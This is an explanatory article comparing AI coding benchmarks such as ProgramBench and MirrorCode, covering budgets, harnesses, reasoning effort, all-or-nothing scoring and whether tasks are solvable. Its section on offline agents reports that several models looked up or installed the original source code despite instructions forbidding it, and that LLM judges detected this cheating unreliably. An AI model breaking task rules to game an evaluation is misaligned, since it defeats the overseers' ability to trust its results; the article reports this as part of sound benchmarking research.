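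Part of the difference in length comes from missing features, because a version in this comparison could still fail a quarter of the tests. The choice of language also matters. Python usually needs fewer lines than C, and the difference in length was largest for programs originally written in C or C++ and smallest for those in Rust. The originals may also contain code for situations that the tests don't cover.

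Short code in a few files isn't necessarily bad. A thousand-line tool can work well in one file, and someone who only wants to run it may not care. The layout matters more to anyone who has to maintain the program. Yang told Snorkel AI that it would be a meaningful achievement for a model to score 80% with everything in single Python files, but that people could still ask more of it. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use either, so a far slower version of the original program can still pass.

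GPT-5.4 did most of its probing early and then wrote nearly all of its code in one step, while the Claude models kept switching between probing and writing. In 39.5% of its attempts, GPT-5.4 never changed a file after creating it. Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 18 changes to existing files per attempt, and its largest single edit typically accounted for 44% of the finished code. An agent that never revises its code can't fix differences that appear only when it runs its program and the original side by side. That may be one reason why GPT-5.4 scored lower than the larger Claude models, but the team didn't test this.

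### A rule against the original's language

The originals are public, and many are popular, so models have probably seen some of their source code in training. A model might copy parts of a program from memory instead of working out its behaviour. To investigate, Yang and colleagues repeated the runs but required the agent to use a different language from the original.

In the first set of runs, the models used the original program's language half the time. They chose Python most often, in 36% of attempts, although none of the original programs is written in Python. Under the new rule, Python's share rose to 51%.

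Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2% and the others stayed about the same. If the scores had depended mainly on copying, they should have fallen for every model. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may be poor judges of which language suits them, so forcing them to switch can lead them to a better one. Python can be good enough. When GPT-5.5 became the first model to resolve a task, a week after launch, it rebuilt a C program called cmatrix entirely in Python.

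But the rule affected some models more than others. GPT-5.4 had already used Python in 79% of its attempts, so it had to change language in at most about a fifth of them. Its improvement must have come from those attempts, the different instructions, or chance variation between runs. Opus 4.7 preferred Rust and Go and had used Python in only 14% of its attempts, so it had to change much more often.

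The Opus scores may therefore have fallen because the models had less use for code they remembered, or because they wrote worse programs in a language they wouldn't have chosen. The other models' steady scores don't rule out copying, because a model can translate remembered code into another language. If the models did remember some of the source code, that probably raised their scores, but it still didn't enable any of them to rebuild a whole program.

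## Budgets, tools and feedback: what the agent is given

In June 2026, seven weeks after ProgramBench came out, Epoch AI and the non-profit METR released a benchmark called MirrorCode. It sets nearly the same task, rebuilding a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt none of the 200 programs in ProgramBench, but it solved 56% of MirrorCode, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

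Both benchmarks count a task as solved only if the new program passes every test, so that rule can't explain the gap. Failed attempts on MirrorCode typically pass at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. On ProgramBench, only 207 of the 1,800 attempts at launch passed at least 75%.

A score depends on the agent's budget and the feedback it gets, as well as on the model and the harness. MirrorCode's agents had far more money and time, and could see many of the tests.

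### The same job under different conditions

The table compares ProgramBench at launch with MirrorCode as its paper describes it.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Size of the originals | Median 8,635 lines, maximum 2.7 million | Examples include 16,000, 61,000 and 87,000 lines |
| Vetting of tasks | Mostly automated, with an audit of all 200 | By hand, at least for the first four |
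| Tests the agent can see | None | About 66% on average |
| Held-out tests | All | About 34% on average |
| Token or cost limit | None | 1 billion tokens, except on large programs |
| Time limit | 6 hours | None |
| Step limit | 1,000 | None reported |
| Programming language | The agent's choice | Set by the task |
| Spending by Opus 4.7 | $3.81 per attempt on average | $251 on one program, gotree |
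| Solved by Opus 4.7 | 0% | 56% |

Epoch AI gives the agent a tool that runs its program against the visible tests, with no limit on the number of runs. A third of the tests are hidden because an agent that could see them all could store the expected answers.

An agent working on ProgramBench can also check its program against the original on any input, so in principle it can find all of its mistakes, but only if it thinks of the right inputs. In the gron task, for instance, it has to think of checking which exit code a file with a missing bracket produces. A visible test with such a file would point it to this case. Failing visible tests would also show the agent that it isn't finished and give it a list of things to fix. Without them, a ProgramBench agent that has run out of ideas for inputs has no sign that anything is wrong.

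MirrorCode and ProgramBench also select programs differently. Yang and colleagues note that MirrorCode's developers vetted their first four programs by hand, looking for ones that had documentation close to a full specification and that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild. ProgramBench's tests can cover any consistent behavior of the original program. MirrorCode's programs may therefore be easier to rebuild, whatever the agent's budget.

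Program length doesn't explain much of the gap between MirrorCode and ProgramBench results. All the models tested on MirrorCode reliably rebuilt its small programs, and some rebuilt much longer ones. At launch, no model rebuilt even the shortest programs in ProgramBench. Line counts are also only a rough guide to the size of a task. One MirrorCode target, qsv_select, only selects and reorders columns in a table, yet it is listed at 87,000 lines, probably because that figure covers the whole qsv toolkit.

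A reader commenting under the Epoch Brief makes the related objection that most of MirrorCode's programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so an agent can write the functions one at a time. That would make the programs easier than their length suggests, although many of ProgramBench's small utilities fit the same description.

### Fourteen hours on gotree, 19 days on another program

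gotree is a toolkit for biologists. It reads and edits phylogenetic trees, which show how species or genes descend from common ancestors, and it has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the benchmark's own page, estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. The test they failed covers an unusual case in a rarely used command for changing dates in a tree. Under the benchmark's rule, gotree therefore remains unsolved, though Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect and describes the program as reimplemented. The MirrorCode paper, as quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both achieved this in several programming languages for $100 to $400.

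The human estimate is rough because its upper end is more than eight times its lower end. But even two weeks of work is a much larger job than any repair in SWE-bench Verified.

On ProgramBench, the same run would have hit the six-hour limit before it was half done, and it cost about 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average attempt there. According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task, even when the work would take a person weeks. ProgramBench has no such cap, but most models tested on it cost no more than that to run.

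In the most extreme example, a single attempt at one of MirrorCode's largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, while all 200 of Opus 4.7's attempts on ProgramBench together cost about $760. That attempt probably didn't produce a perfect program, since The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the "large" group.

A big budget doesn't make every program feasible. Across all models, languages and attempts, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect version, and four more had a version that passed over 99% of the tests. The models struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, but also with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. A dollar buys different amounts of work from different models. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

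### Most agents stopped early

On ProgramBench, few agents came near their limits. In 98.1% of the 1,800 attempts at launch, the agent submitted its program by its own choice. Another 1.9% ran out of time, and a single attempt reached the limit of 1,000 steps. The models differed enormously in how much work they did before submitting:

| Model | Average calls to the model | Average cost per task | Attempts that ran out of time |
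|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 475 | $27.09 | 5 of 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 260 | $11.38 | 29 of 200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | $1.51 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93 | $3.81 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | $0.33 | 0 |

One call can contain several commands. Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task, Opus 4.7 used 157 and GPT-5.4 used 17. With 17 commands, GPT-5.4 had to read the documentation, explore the original program, and write, compile and test the new one. Unless it packed many checks into one command, it is unlikely to have worked out how gron handles odd keys, sorting order and exit codes, let alone how a database behaves.

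More work did not guarantee a better result. Sonnet 4.6 spent seven times as much per task as Opus 4.7, but had fewer tasks that counted as "almost resolved".

Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not artificially hold the models back. ProgramBench's website, *Can language models rebuild programs from scratch?* (2026), adds that the agents never filled their context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and attributes the low scores mainly to the models' abilities.

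The narrow version of this claim is well supported for most of the models. If GPT-5.4 stops after 17 commands, giving it 12 hours instead of six won't change anything. The claim is less well supported for Opus 4.6, which was still working when time ran out on about one task in seven.

An agent that stops early may not have done its best. Elicitation is researchers' term for getting a model to show what it can do, through better instructions, tools, settings or budgets. The objection to ProgramBench's launch results is that the evaluation under-elicited the models, because it gave the agents plenty of time but didn't push them to use it.

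The settings probably mattered here. Yang and colleagues ran every model with its vendor's defaults. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Opus 4.7 uses fewer tools and reasons more by default, and that Anthropic suggests a higher effort setting to increase tool use. Opus 4.7 made about a third as many calls as Opus 4.6 in ProgramBench, which fits that description.

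### The same model with more effort

Within a week of launch, the ProgramBench team had results that tested this objection directly. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they think before and between actions. The team ran GPT-5.5 at three settings and Opus 4.7 at two, in the same harness and on the same 200 tasks. The counts below come from the percentages on the leaderboard of 11 May:

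| Model and effort | Resolved | Almost resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 1 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, default | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0 | 9 |

When its effort setting was raised from default to extra high, GPT-5.5 went from three almost-resolved tasks to 27, too large a change to be chance. It ranked below Opus 4.7 at the default setting but far ahead at extra high, so it could clearly do more than its default runs showed. Opus 4.7 gained only three tasks, which could be luck, so more effort doesn't help every model equally.

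The resolved rate barely changed. GPT-5.5 resolved one task, cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters. ProgramBench co-author Kilian Lieret (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 had chosen different languages at the two higher settings, C and Python.

SuanNi's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* compares the attempts at cmatrix. At the default setting, GPT-5.5's attempt cost $1.04 and had two mistakes. The program rejected `--`, a standard marker for the end of a command's options, and it permanently stopped reading the keyboard the first time it found no key pressed. At the high setting, the attempt cost $3.17. GPT-5.5 tried more than 40 combinations of options on the original program, wrote its own version and then corrected it five times. That version passed every test.

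Opus 4.7 at extra high effort spent $10.74 on cmatrix and still failed 19 tests. It rejected colour names that contained capital letters and returned exit code 1 for an invalid colour, where the original returns 0. Running the original once with a capitalised colour and once with an invalid one would have revealed both errors. The agent made 178 calls, so it had enough opportunity to try those inputs but didn't. Visible tests might have led it to try them.

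### A harness that makes the agent check its work

A harness can also keep an agent from stopping too soon. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramGym*, a separate project led from Xiamen University, built one for tasks like ProgramBench's and called it Program-Agent. It divides the work into stages, each in a fresh session:

1. An analyst explores the original program and writes down how it behaves. It can't write any of the new program's code.
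2. An implementer writes the new program from those notes, without access to the original.
3. The analyst runs both programs, compares them and lists the differences for the implementer to fix.

The second and third stages then alternate for up to five rounds of implementation. After each round, the harness checks that the code still compiles. If it doesn't, and a retry fails too, the harness goes back to the last version that worked.

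The team tested Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, in two harnesses. It passed an average of 34.9% of ProgramBench's tests in Claude Code and 55.7% in Program-Agent, which was built for the task. The second score is higher than the average that Opus 4.7, a frontier model, achieved at launch in a simple harness.

Most of the gain seems to come from the repeated checking. A version of the model that the team trained on similar tasks passed 42.8% of the tests in Claude Code and about the same share, 43.5%, after one round in Program-Agent. It passed 54.1% after three rounds and 56.3% after five. Extra rounds also use more computation, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the harness's design from the effect of a larger budget.

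The benefit of Program-Agent depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already passed 57.7% of the tests in Claude Code, gained only 1.3 points from it. As with reasoning effort, changing the harness did not change the number of fully rebuilt programs. The original Qwen model resolved one task in each harness, and DeepSeek resolved none in either.

Harnesses affect scores on easier benchmarks too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI reports 88% for GPT-5.5, but the model scored 81% to 83% when run in mini-SWE-agent, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). That difference is enough to narrow or reverse its lead over the Claude models.

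ProgramBench's developers knowingly chose a basic harness, mini-SWE-agent. They argue on the ProgramBench website that commercial harnesses such as Claude Code change constantly and without notice, while a small, stable one allows fair comparisons for years. They also warn that tuning a harness for a handful of tasks can exaggerate how well agents build software in general. These are good reasons to use mini-SWE-agent to compare models, but they don't make its scores a good estimate of the most a model can achieve.

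### Why the agents work offline

Developers routinely look things up online, but ProgramBench's agents have no internet access. Yang and colleagues first tried allowing it, but in an early trial Claude Opus 4.5 identified the project its program came from and downloaded the source code from GitHub.

The team then ran four models with full internet access and instructions that still forbade looking up the source. Nine language models from three companies judged each attempt, and the team counted it as cheating if at least five found a violation. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%. The first three mostly cheated by looking up source code. Some agents copied the project from GitHub, and others installed it through a package manager, a tool for downloading software, and read the saved files.

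Detecting the cheating proved unreliable. For the three models that cheated most, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks, often because the rule was unclear. While rebuilding handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of third-party libraries stored on the machine, but not the code of handlr itself. Five of the nine judges called this cheating. On another task, codesnap, it read the project's public developer documentation, and four judges called that cheating. The team decided that blocking the internet was simpler and more reliable than policing its use.

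The internet block makes the job less like ordinary work, where a developer can read documentation online and install a library. But it probably isn't a major cause of the low scores. According to the website, internet access brought no dramatic improvement, apart from attempts that involved cheating. The block can't explain the gap with MirrorCode either, because MirrorCode's agents also work offline.

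### Two versions of MirrorCode

Even within MirrorCode, a score depends on the set-up. GPT-5.5 solved 44% at launch, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses different tasks and limits from the benchmark's paper, and Epoch AI says the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

The paper covers all 25 programs, with up to six programming languages for each. The leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs. It usually requires each one to be written in Go, which is widely used, and in Ada, which is much rarer and gives models fewer examples to learn from. Each attempt may use 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for most programs in the paper, but it has to finish within seven days, so the 19-day run would not have been allowed.

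The missing small programs could make a large difference to the average score. If all 25 programs count equally, GPT-5.5's 44% is equivalent to solving 11 of them. If it solved all ten small ones, it solved the equivalent of only one of the other 15, or about 7%. On the same assumptions, Opus 4.7's 56% corresponds to about 27% on the medium and large programs. These figures are estimates.

### What the comparison can't separate

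ProgramBench and MirrorCode differ in their programs, tests, harnesses, budgets and language rules. To measure the effect of each difference, someone would have to run the same programs and change one condition at a time, for example by hiding MirrorCode's visible tests but keeping its budget.

In experiments on ProgramBench, higher effort and a better harness both brought programs closer to complete, but neither produced more than one perfect program. This makes visible tests and the choice of programs more likely explanations for MirrorCode's many perfect scores. The budget could still matter, because the cmatrix attempts cost between $1 and $11, and an agent might find its last few errors if it could spend $250.

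Contamination also complicates the comparison. MirrorCode's programs, like ProgramBench's, are open source, so models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation doesn't seem to be the main reason for their success, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

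If models have memorized MirrorCode's 25 programs better than ProgramBench's 200, part of the gap in scores comes from their training data and not from what the agents received during the task.

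## Scoring a task as solved only if every test passes

The resolved rate treats a program that fails one test the same as one that fails them all, so when GPT-5.5 almost resolved 24 more ProgramBench tasks with more effort, its count of resolved tasks rose by only one. How much this rule lowers a score depends on how many tests a task has and whether they tend to fail together.

### The arithmetic of 770 tests

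Suppose a submission has the same probability p of passing each of a task's n tests, and that the tests are independent, so the result of one says nothing about the others. The chance of passing the first two is p × p, and the chance of passing all of them is

P(solved) = pⁿ

The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests. If a submission has a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, its chance of solving the task is about 0.04%. That rises to 46% if the chance per test is 99.9%, and to 93% if it is 99.99%. An even chance of solving the task requires a 99.91% chance of passing each test.

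If a submission passes each of n tests independently with probability p, it passes all of them with probability pⁿ. When failures are rare, this is close to e^(−n(1−p)), where n(1−p) is the average number of failed tests. An average of one failure gives a 37% chance of a perfect result, and an average of five gives less than 1%. At the same p, a longer test suite is therefore harder to pass. At p = 0.999, a submission would pass all of gron's 224 tests about 80% of the time, but it would almost never pass all 14,645 tests of the largest task.

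### Failures that come in groups

In practice, tests of the same feature usually pass or fail together, so their results are not independent. Claude Opus 4.7's largest-budget attempt at cmatrix, for example, failed 19 tests, but its two known mistakes both concerned colour names.

Counting features is more realistic than treating every test as independent. Suppose the 770 tests cover 30 independent features, and each feature's tests pass or fail together. If the agent gets each feature right with probability 0.95, the chance of full success is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The submission passes 95% of the tests on average, but if all 770 tests were independent, the same average would practically never produce a perfect program.

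| Average share of tests passed | Chance of full success with 770 independent tests | Chance of full success with 30 independent features |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | almost 0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 0 | 4% |
| 95% | almost 0 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.04% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 46% | 97% |
| 99.99% | 93% | 99.7% |

The figure of 30 is only an illustration. Most real programs probably fall between the two columns, since an agent can get a feature right for most inputs and wrong for a few.

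Clustering helps in this table because the average is fixed, so the same number of failures falls on fewer attempts. Related errors can hurt when they happen while an agent is working. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. One explanation is that an early mistake causes later ones. For instance, if an agent misreads a file format, every command that relies on that misreading may be wrong, which also lowers the average.

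### Steady progress that looks like a jump

If each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before, the share of features it gets right in the 30-feature program goes from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The chance of full success goes from almost zero to 0.1%, 4%, 21% and 47%. Someone who saw only the chances of full success might think that the first improvement achieved nothing and the last was a breakthrough, although each model halved the errors. Scores on a whole benchmark rise more gradually, because tasks differ in difficulty and their chances of full success start to climb quickly at different times.

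Researchers were debating the same effect in language models long before ProgramBench. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring. As models grow, their chance of getting each token right may rise smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, accuracy is roughly that chance to the power L. The paper concedes that tokens aren't independent, but this formula produces curves much like the published jumps.

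"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compares two ways of scoring arithmetic answers from four sizes of GPT-3. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved steadily with model size. More test questions also showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, both of which give an answer either full credit or none.

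*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a similar pattern in multi-step problems, which resemble programming more closely. Most of the 19 models scored near zero, but scores rose sharply among those trained with the most computation. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how the top five would do on every step except the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. The paper suggests that the apparent jump came from errors accumulating across the steps.

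Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that real jumps are impossible, and other work indicates that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. On an addition task, the models still fell into separate groups of better and worse performers under a continuous measure of error. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once a model's error in predicting its training text falls to a tipping point, and that continuous metrics don't remove that tipping point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but leave others.

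A sudden rise in a resolved rate is weak evidence of a sudden rise in ability. One way to check is to see whether the share of tests passed also jumped. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends this kind of check, as well as looking at easy and hard tasks separately, before claiming that an ability has emerged.

### What one failed test can mean

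Yang and colleagues defend ProgramBench's strict rule by arguing that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. For example, a version of zstd that fails only the test with a damaged file might return corrupted data without warning. On a task with 770 tests, that failure would lower the share of tests passed by only 0.13 percentage points. This is one reason they trust that share only for comparing models.

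But a failed test can be trivial. Gotree counted as unsolved because of one failed test for a rarely used command. Neither the share of tests passed nor the strict rule distinguishes this failure from the one in zstd, because both give every test the same weight.

Critics of ProgramBench object that the threshold hides the distribution of results, and that the same scoring rule would make any benchmark look hard. Opus 4.7 solved 87.6% of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. If someone split those repairs at random into ten bundles of 50 and required every repair in a bundle to succeed, each bundle would have about a 0.1% chance of passing, and the same model would almost certainly score zero.

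The comparison isn't entirely fair to ProgramBench, because unrelated repairs are each useful without the others, whereas the features of one program belong together more naturally. How closely they belong together depends on the user. A company that replaces jq with a new version in hundreds of existing scripts may rely on behaviour nobody remembers, while a person who uses three of its commands would never notice most of the errors.

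### Partial credit and lower thresholds

The simplest alternative to requiring every test to pass is to report the average share of tests passed. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer et al., 2026), a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, compares several ways of scoring the same attempts. On HarveyAI-Lab, a set of legal tasks with about 60 checks each, only 0.17% of attempts passed every check, although the average attempt passed 29.3% of them. Another 8.2% of attempts passed at least 80% of the checks but not all. The gap was much smaller on τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents and has far fewer checks per task: 80% of attempts passed every check, and the average attempt passed 89%.

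The order of the agents hardly changed on either benchmark. This suggests that a strict rule can still rank agents well when it gives them all low scores, but the comparison covered only five agents on HarveyAI-Lab and seven on τ²-bench. Ranking also requires at least a few successes, so the strict rule gives no ranking when every model scores zero, as in ProgramBench's launch results.

A plain average is also biased, since a feature with 200 tests counts twenty times as much as one with ten. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark for building whole projects, lets each test have its own weight and divides the total weight of the passed tests by the total weight of all tests. Weights could distinguish the zstd failure from the gotree one, but someone would have to choose them for each program, and ProgramBench has almost 250,000 tests.

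ProgramBench's almost-resolved rate allows a submission to fail up to 5% of the tests, but it also has a sharp threshold. With 770 independent tests, a submission that has a 94% chance of passing each one has about a 12% chance of reaching the threshold. If its chance of passing each test is 96%, its chance of reaching the threshold is 92%. The failures can be in any of the tests, including the one for corrupted files.

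Moving the pass threshold also changes which models a benchmark can distinguish. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) tests this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that normally award points for better solutions. By average contest score, the ten best models formed three statistically distinct groups. When a pass required a result at least as good as the median human contestant's, the ten became indistinguishable, and five models passed 39 of the 40 problems. Requiring a result as good as the contest winner's split recent models into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every problem.

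Partial credit up to the median human didn't help distinguish the best models either, because they differed mainly in how far they exceeded that level. On ProgramBench at launch, models differed only in how close they came to passing every test, so partial credit was informative. It will become less informative as models improve, because no program can score higher than one that passes every test.

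### Rubrics that let some failures block

Some benchmarks, like code reviewers, treat some faults as more serious than others. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 tasks from Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Staff-level engineers wrote 1,287 criteria, but an attempt can fail only on the 374 most serious, or about six per task out of a median of 22. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts in November 2026.

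The formula pⁿ roughly estimates how this choice affects the score. If the blocking criteria were independent and equally hard, a 52% pass rate with six of them would mean the model met each one about 90% of the time. Under the same assumptions, making all 22 criteria blocking would lower the pass rate to about 10% with no change in the model's work.

Under this rule, a single error can still fail an otherwise strong attempt, for example if the agent's final report claims a check that it never ran. Heiner et al. say the rule is deliberately strict, because one overstated claim from a colleague makes a reviewer doubt the rest.

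*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines blocking rules with partial credit. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote its 100 tasks, and the builders selected them to be hard for current frontier models. The median task has ten weighted criteria, and the weights in each task add up to one. Some criteria are blockers. Failing one caps the score below full credit, for example at 60%, whereas failing a blocker in FrontierCode reduces the score to zero. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and failing a gate reduces the score to zero.

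Seven models attempted each task five times, and the results look very different depending on the rule:

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
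| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Gemini has no valid attempt at one task, which leaves 699 pairs of a model and a task. The model earned full credit on every attempt in 26 pairs and zero on every attempt in 14. The other 659, or 94%, fall in between, and an all-or-nothing rule counts each of them as either a success or a failure. The success rate is 3.7% if success requires full credit on every attempt, but 98% if it requires only some credit on at least one attempt.

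Requiring every test to pass can also change which model ranks first. Opus 5.5 has a higher average score than GPT-6 Astra, but the difference is not statistically significant. Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once in five attempts, while Astra fully solved more tasks on all five. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 suits someone who can try several times and check the results, while Astra suits someone who needs a single attempt to be right.

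Blockers and gates affected only about one attempt in ten. Without them, Opus 5.5's average would rise by 3.7 points and the ranking would stay the same. But they can greatly change the scores on a single task. On one involving Asynq, a tool for managing queues of background jobs, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

Partial credit doesn't always reveal differences between models either. On the hardest task, extending a compiler called CirC, all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%.

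### Problems with no perfect answer

For some problems nobody knows the best possible solution, so "correct" can't be the standard. Mang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCS*, collected 156 of them. In one, a program has to fill a bag with the most valuable treasure it can, within limits on weight and volume. The score is

score = 100 × (value − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

where the baseline is the value that a simple method achieves and the reference is the value from an expert's program. Scores stop at 0 and 100. GPT-5 scored 74 on this problem. A programming contest may also award points for parts of a problem, but usually only if a program passes every test in a part. The FrontierCS formula rewards each small improvement.

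At launch, the best model on the contest-style problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro, averaged 29 points on its first attempts, compared with 95 for human experts. It beat the simple baseline on 65% of the problems, so pass/fail scoring that counted those problems as solved would have more than doubled its score.

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) switched the benchmark's main measure to an all-or-nothing rule. For most of its 48 tasks, the researchers took the code published with a research paper, deleted the part that contained the paper's contribution and asked agents to write something better. An agent passes only if it beats the original on every metric and every hidden workload. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, and 16 tasks were not passed by any agent. Most attempts with a higher combined score than the original failed because they fell short on at least one measure.

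In one task, the agent must make video-generation software at least 4% faster while keeping the picture quality almost the same. An average score could reward a version that is much faster but ruins the picture, which is a good reason to require every test to pass.

The strict rule also hides differences between passing solutions. In a task about looking up database entries privately, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 found a way to shrink each lookup far more than any other passing agent. It received the same pass as the others, and GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher combined score despite a much smaller reduction. The researchers noticed the idea only when they read the code.

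Ordinary pass/fail tests can also hide such differences. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 whose tests measure a quantity, such as running time, but report only whether it meets a limit. On one task, every attempt by three models passed, but Claude Opus 5's typical solution was 10.9 times faster than the starting code, while the other two models' were 1.3 times faster.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

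If the tests are thorough, all-or-nothing scoring suits work that has to function without anyone checking or finishing it, such as a replacement for a program that many scripts depend on.

The share of tests passed, preferably reported with the full spread of results, is more useful for comparing models on tasks that none of them can finish. A 95% threshold helps find programs that a person could perhaps complete by hand, provided someone checks which tests failed. Blocking criteria suit code that a team will review and maintain, since they separate faults that would stop a release from those a reviewer would mention but let pass. A continuous score, combined with a strict requirement that the result still works, suits tasks where the aim is to make something faster or smaller.

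A benchmark can support more than one of these rules. In sudo L7, the grader judges every criterion without knowing how serious it is, and the software applies the blocking rule afterwards. Anyone with the stored judgments can calculate the score under a different rule without running the models again.

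## Checking that a hard task can be solved

When a task counts as solved only if every test passes, one unfair test makes it unsolvable. Suppose one test in a thousand, at random, required something no agent could find out. Only 46% of tasks with 770 tests would have no such test, so even a perfect programmer could not score above about 46% on a benchmark made of these tasks.

A zero on a task can mean that the task is hard, and the agent failed even though it could have found everything it needed. The task may also be impossible, like rebuilding an online chess client without an internet connection. It may be underspecified, so that the tests require something the agent has no reasonable way to learn. Or the grading may be wrong, so that a correct solution fails. The score is zero in every case, but it measures the model only if the task is solvable and the grading is right.

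### The charge that ProgramBench is impossible

The forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* bases its argument on seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. According to the post, the hidden tests cover two subcommands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent being tested. One finds stretches where the same letter repeats, and the other, `kfreq`, counts short sequences. The agent that wrote the tests knew of both from the source code.

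An agent taking the benchmark could still find the missing subcommands by trying every possible name. At a thousand tries per second, a script would get through all four-letter names in about eight minutes and all five-letter names in a little over three hours, about half the time limit. But the agent has no sign that a subcommand is missing, so it has no reason to start. According to the post, hidden features like these don't make a task literally impossible, but they make it extremely hard in a way that has little to do with intelligence.

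Readers of the post raised three more objections. One found a task in which the original program failed 79 of its own tests, about 10% of the total. The same reader pointed to a task on which Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually the weaker model, scored 71.5%. Another reader asked how human programmers would score, since a model's zero means much less if they would score zero too.

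The 79 failed tests don't affect the score. The benchmark's files list them as ignored, because Yang and colleagues filtered out every test that the original program did not pass consistently. The list suggests that the test-writing agent made many mistakes, and that the benchmark depends on this filter to remove them. The filter can't remove a test of `kfreq`, though, because the original program passes it.

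The gap between the two models is also weak evidence that the task is faulty. Sonnet's result shows that a submission can pass most of the tests. Each model had only one attempt, and a program that crashes on startup fails almost every test, so one bad attempt by Opus could produce a gap this large. Reading the log of that attempt or running it again would show whether this happened.

It is still unclear whether people can solve these tasks. Yang and colleagues did not test human programmers, but they estimate that an average task could take a person or a team days, weeks or even months.

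### What the original program can reveal

Yang and colleagues argue that the way the tasks are built guarantees that each one can be solved. Each test checks behaviour that is visible and repeatable, and the agent can run the same command on the original program to see the right answer. The original program passes all the tests, so at least one solution exists. The agent can work in any general-purpose language because, according to computing theory, each can reproduce the behaviour of a program written in another.

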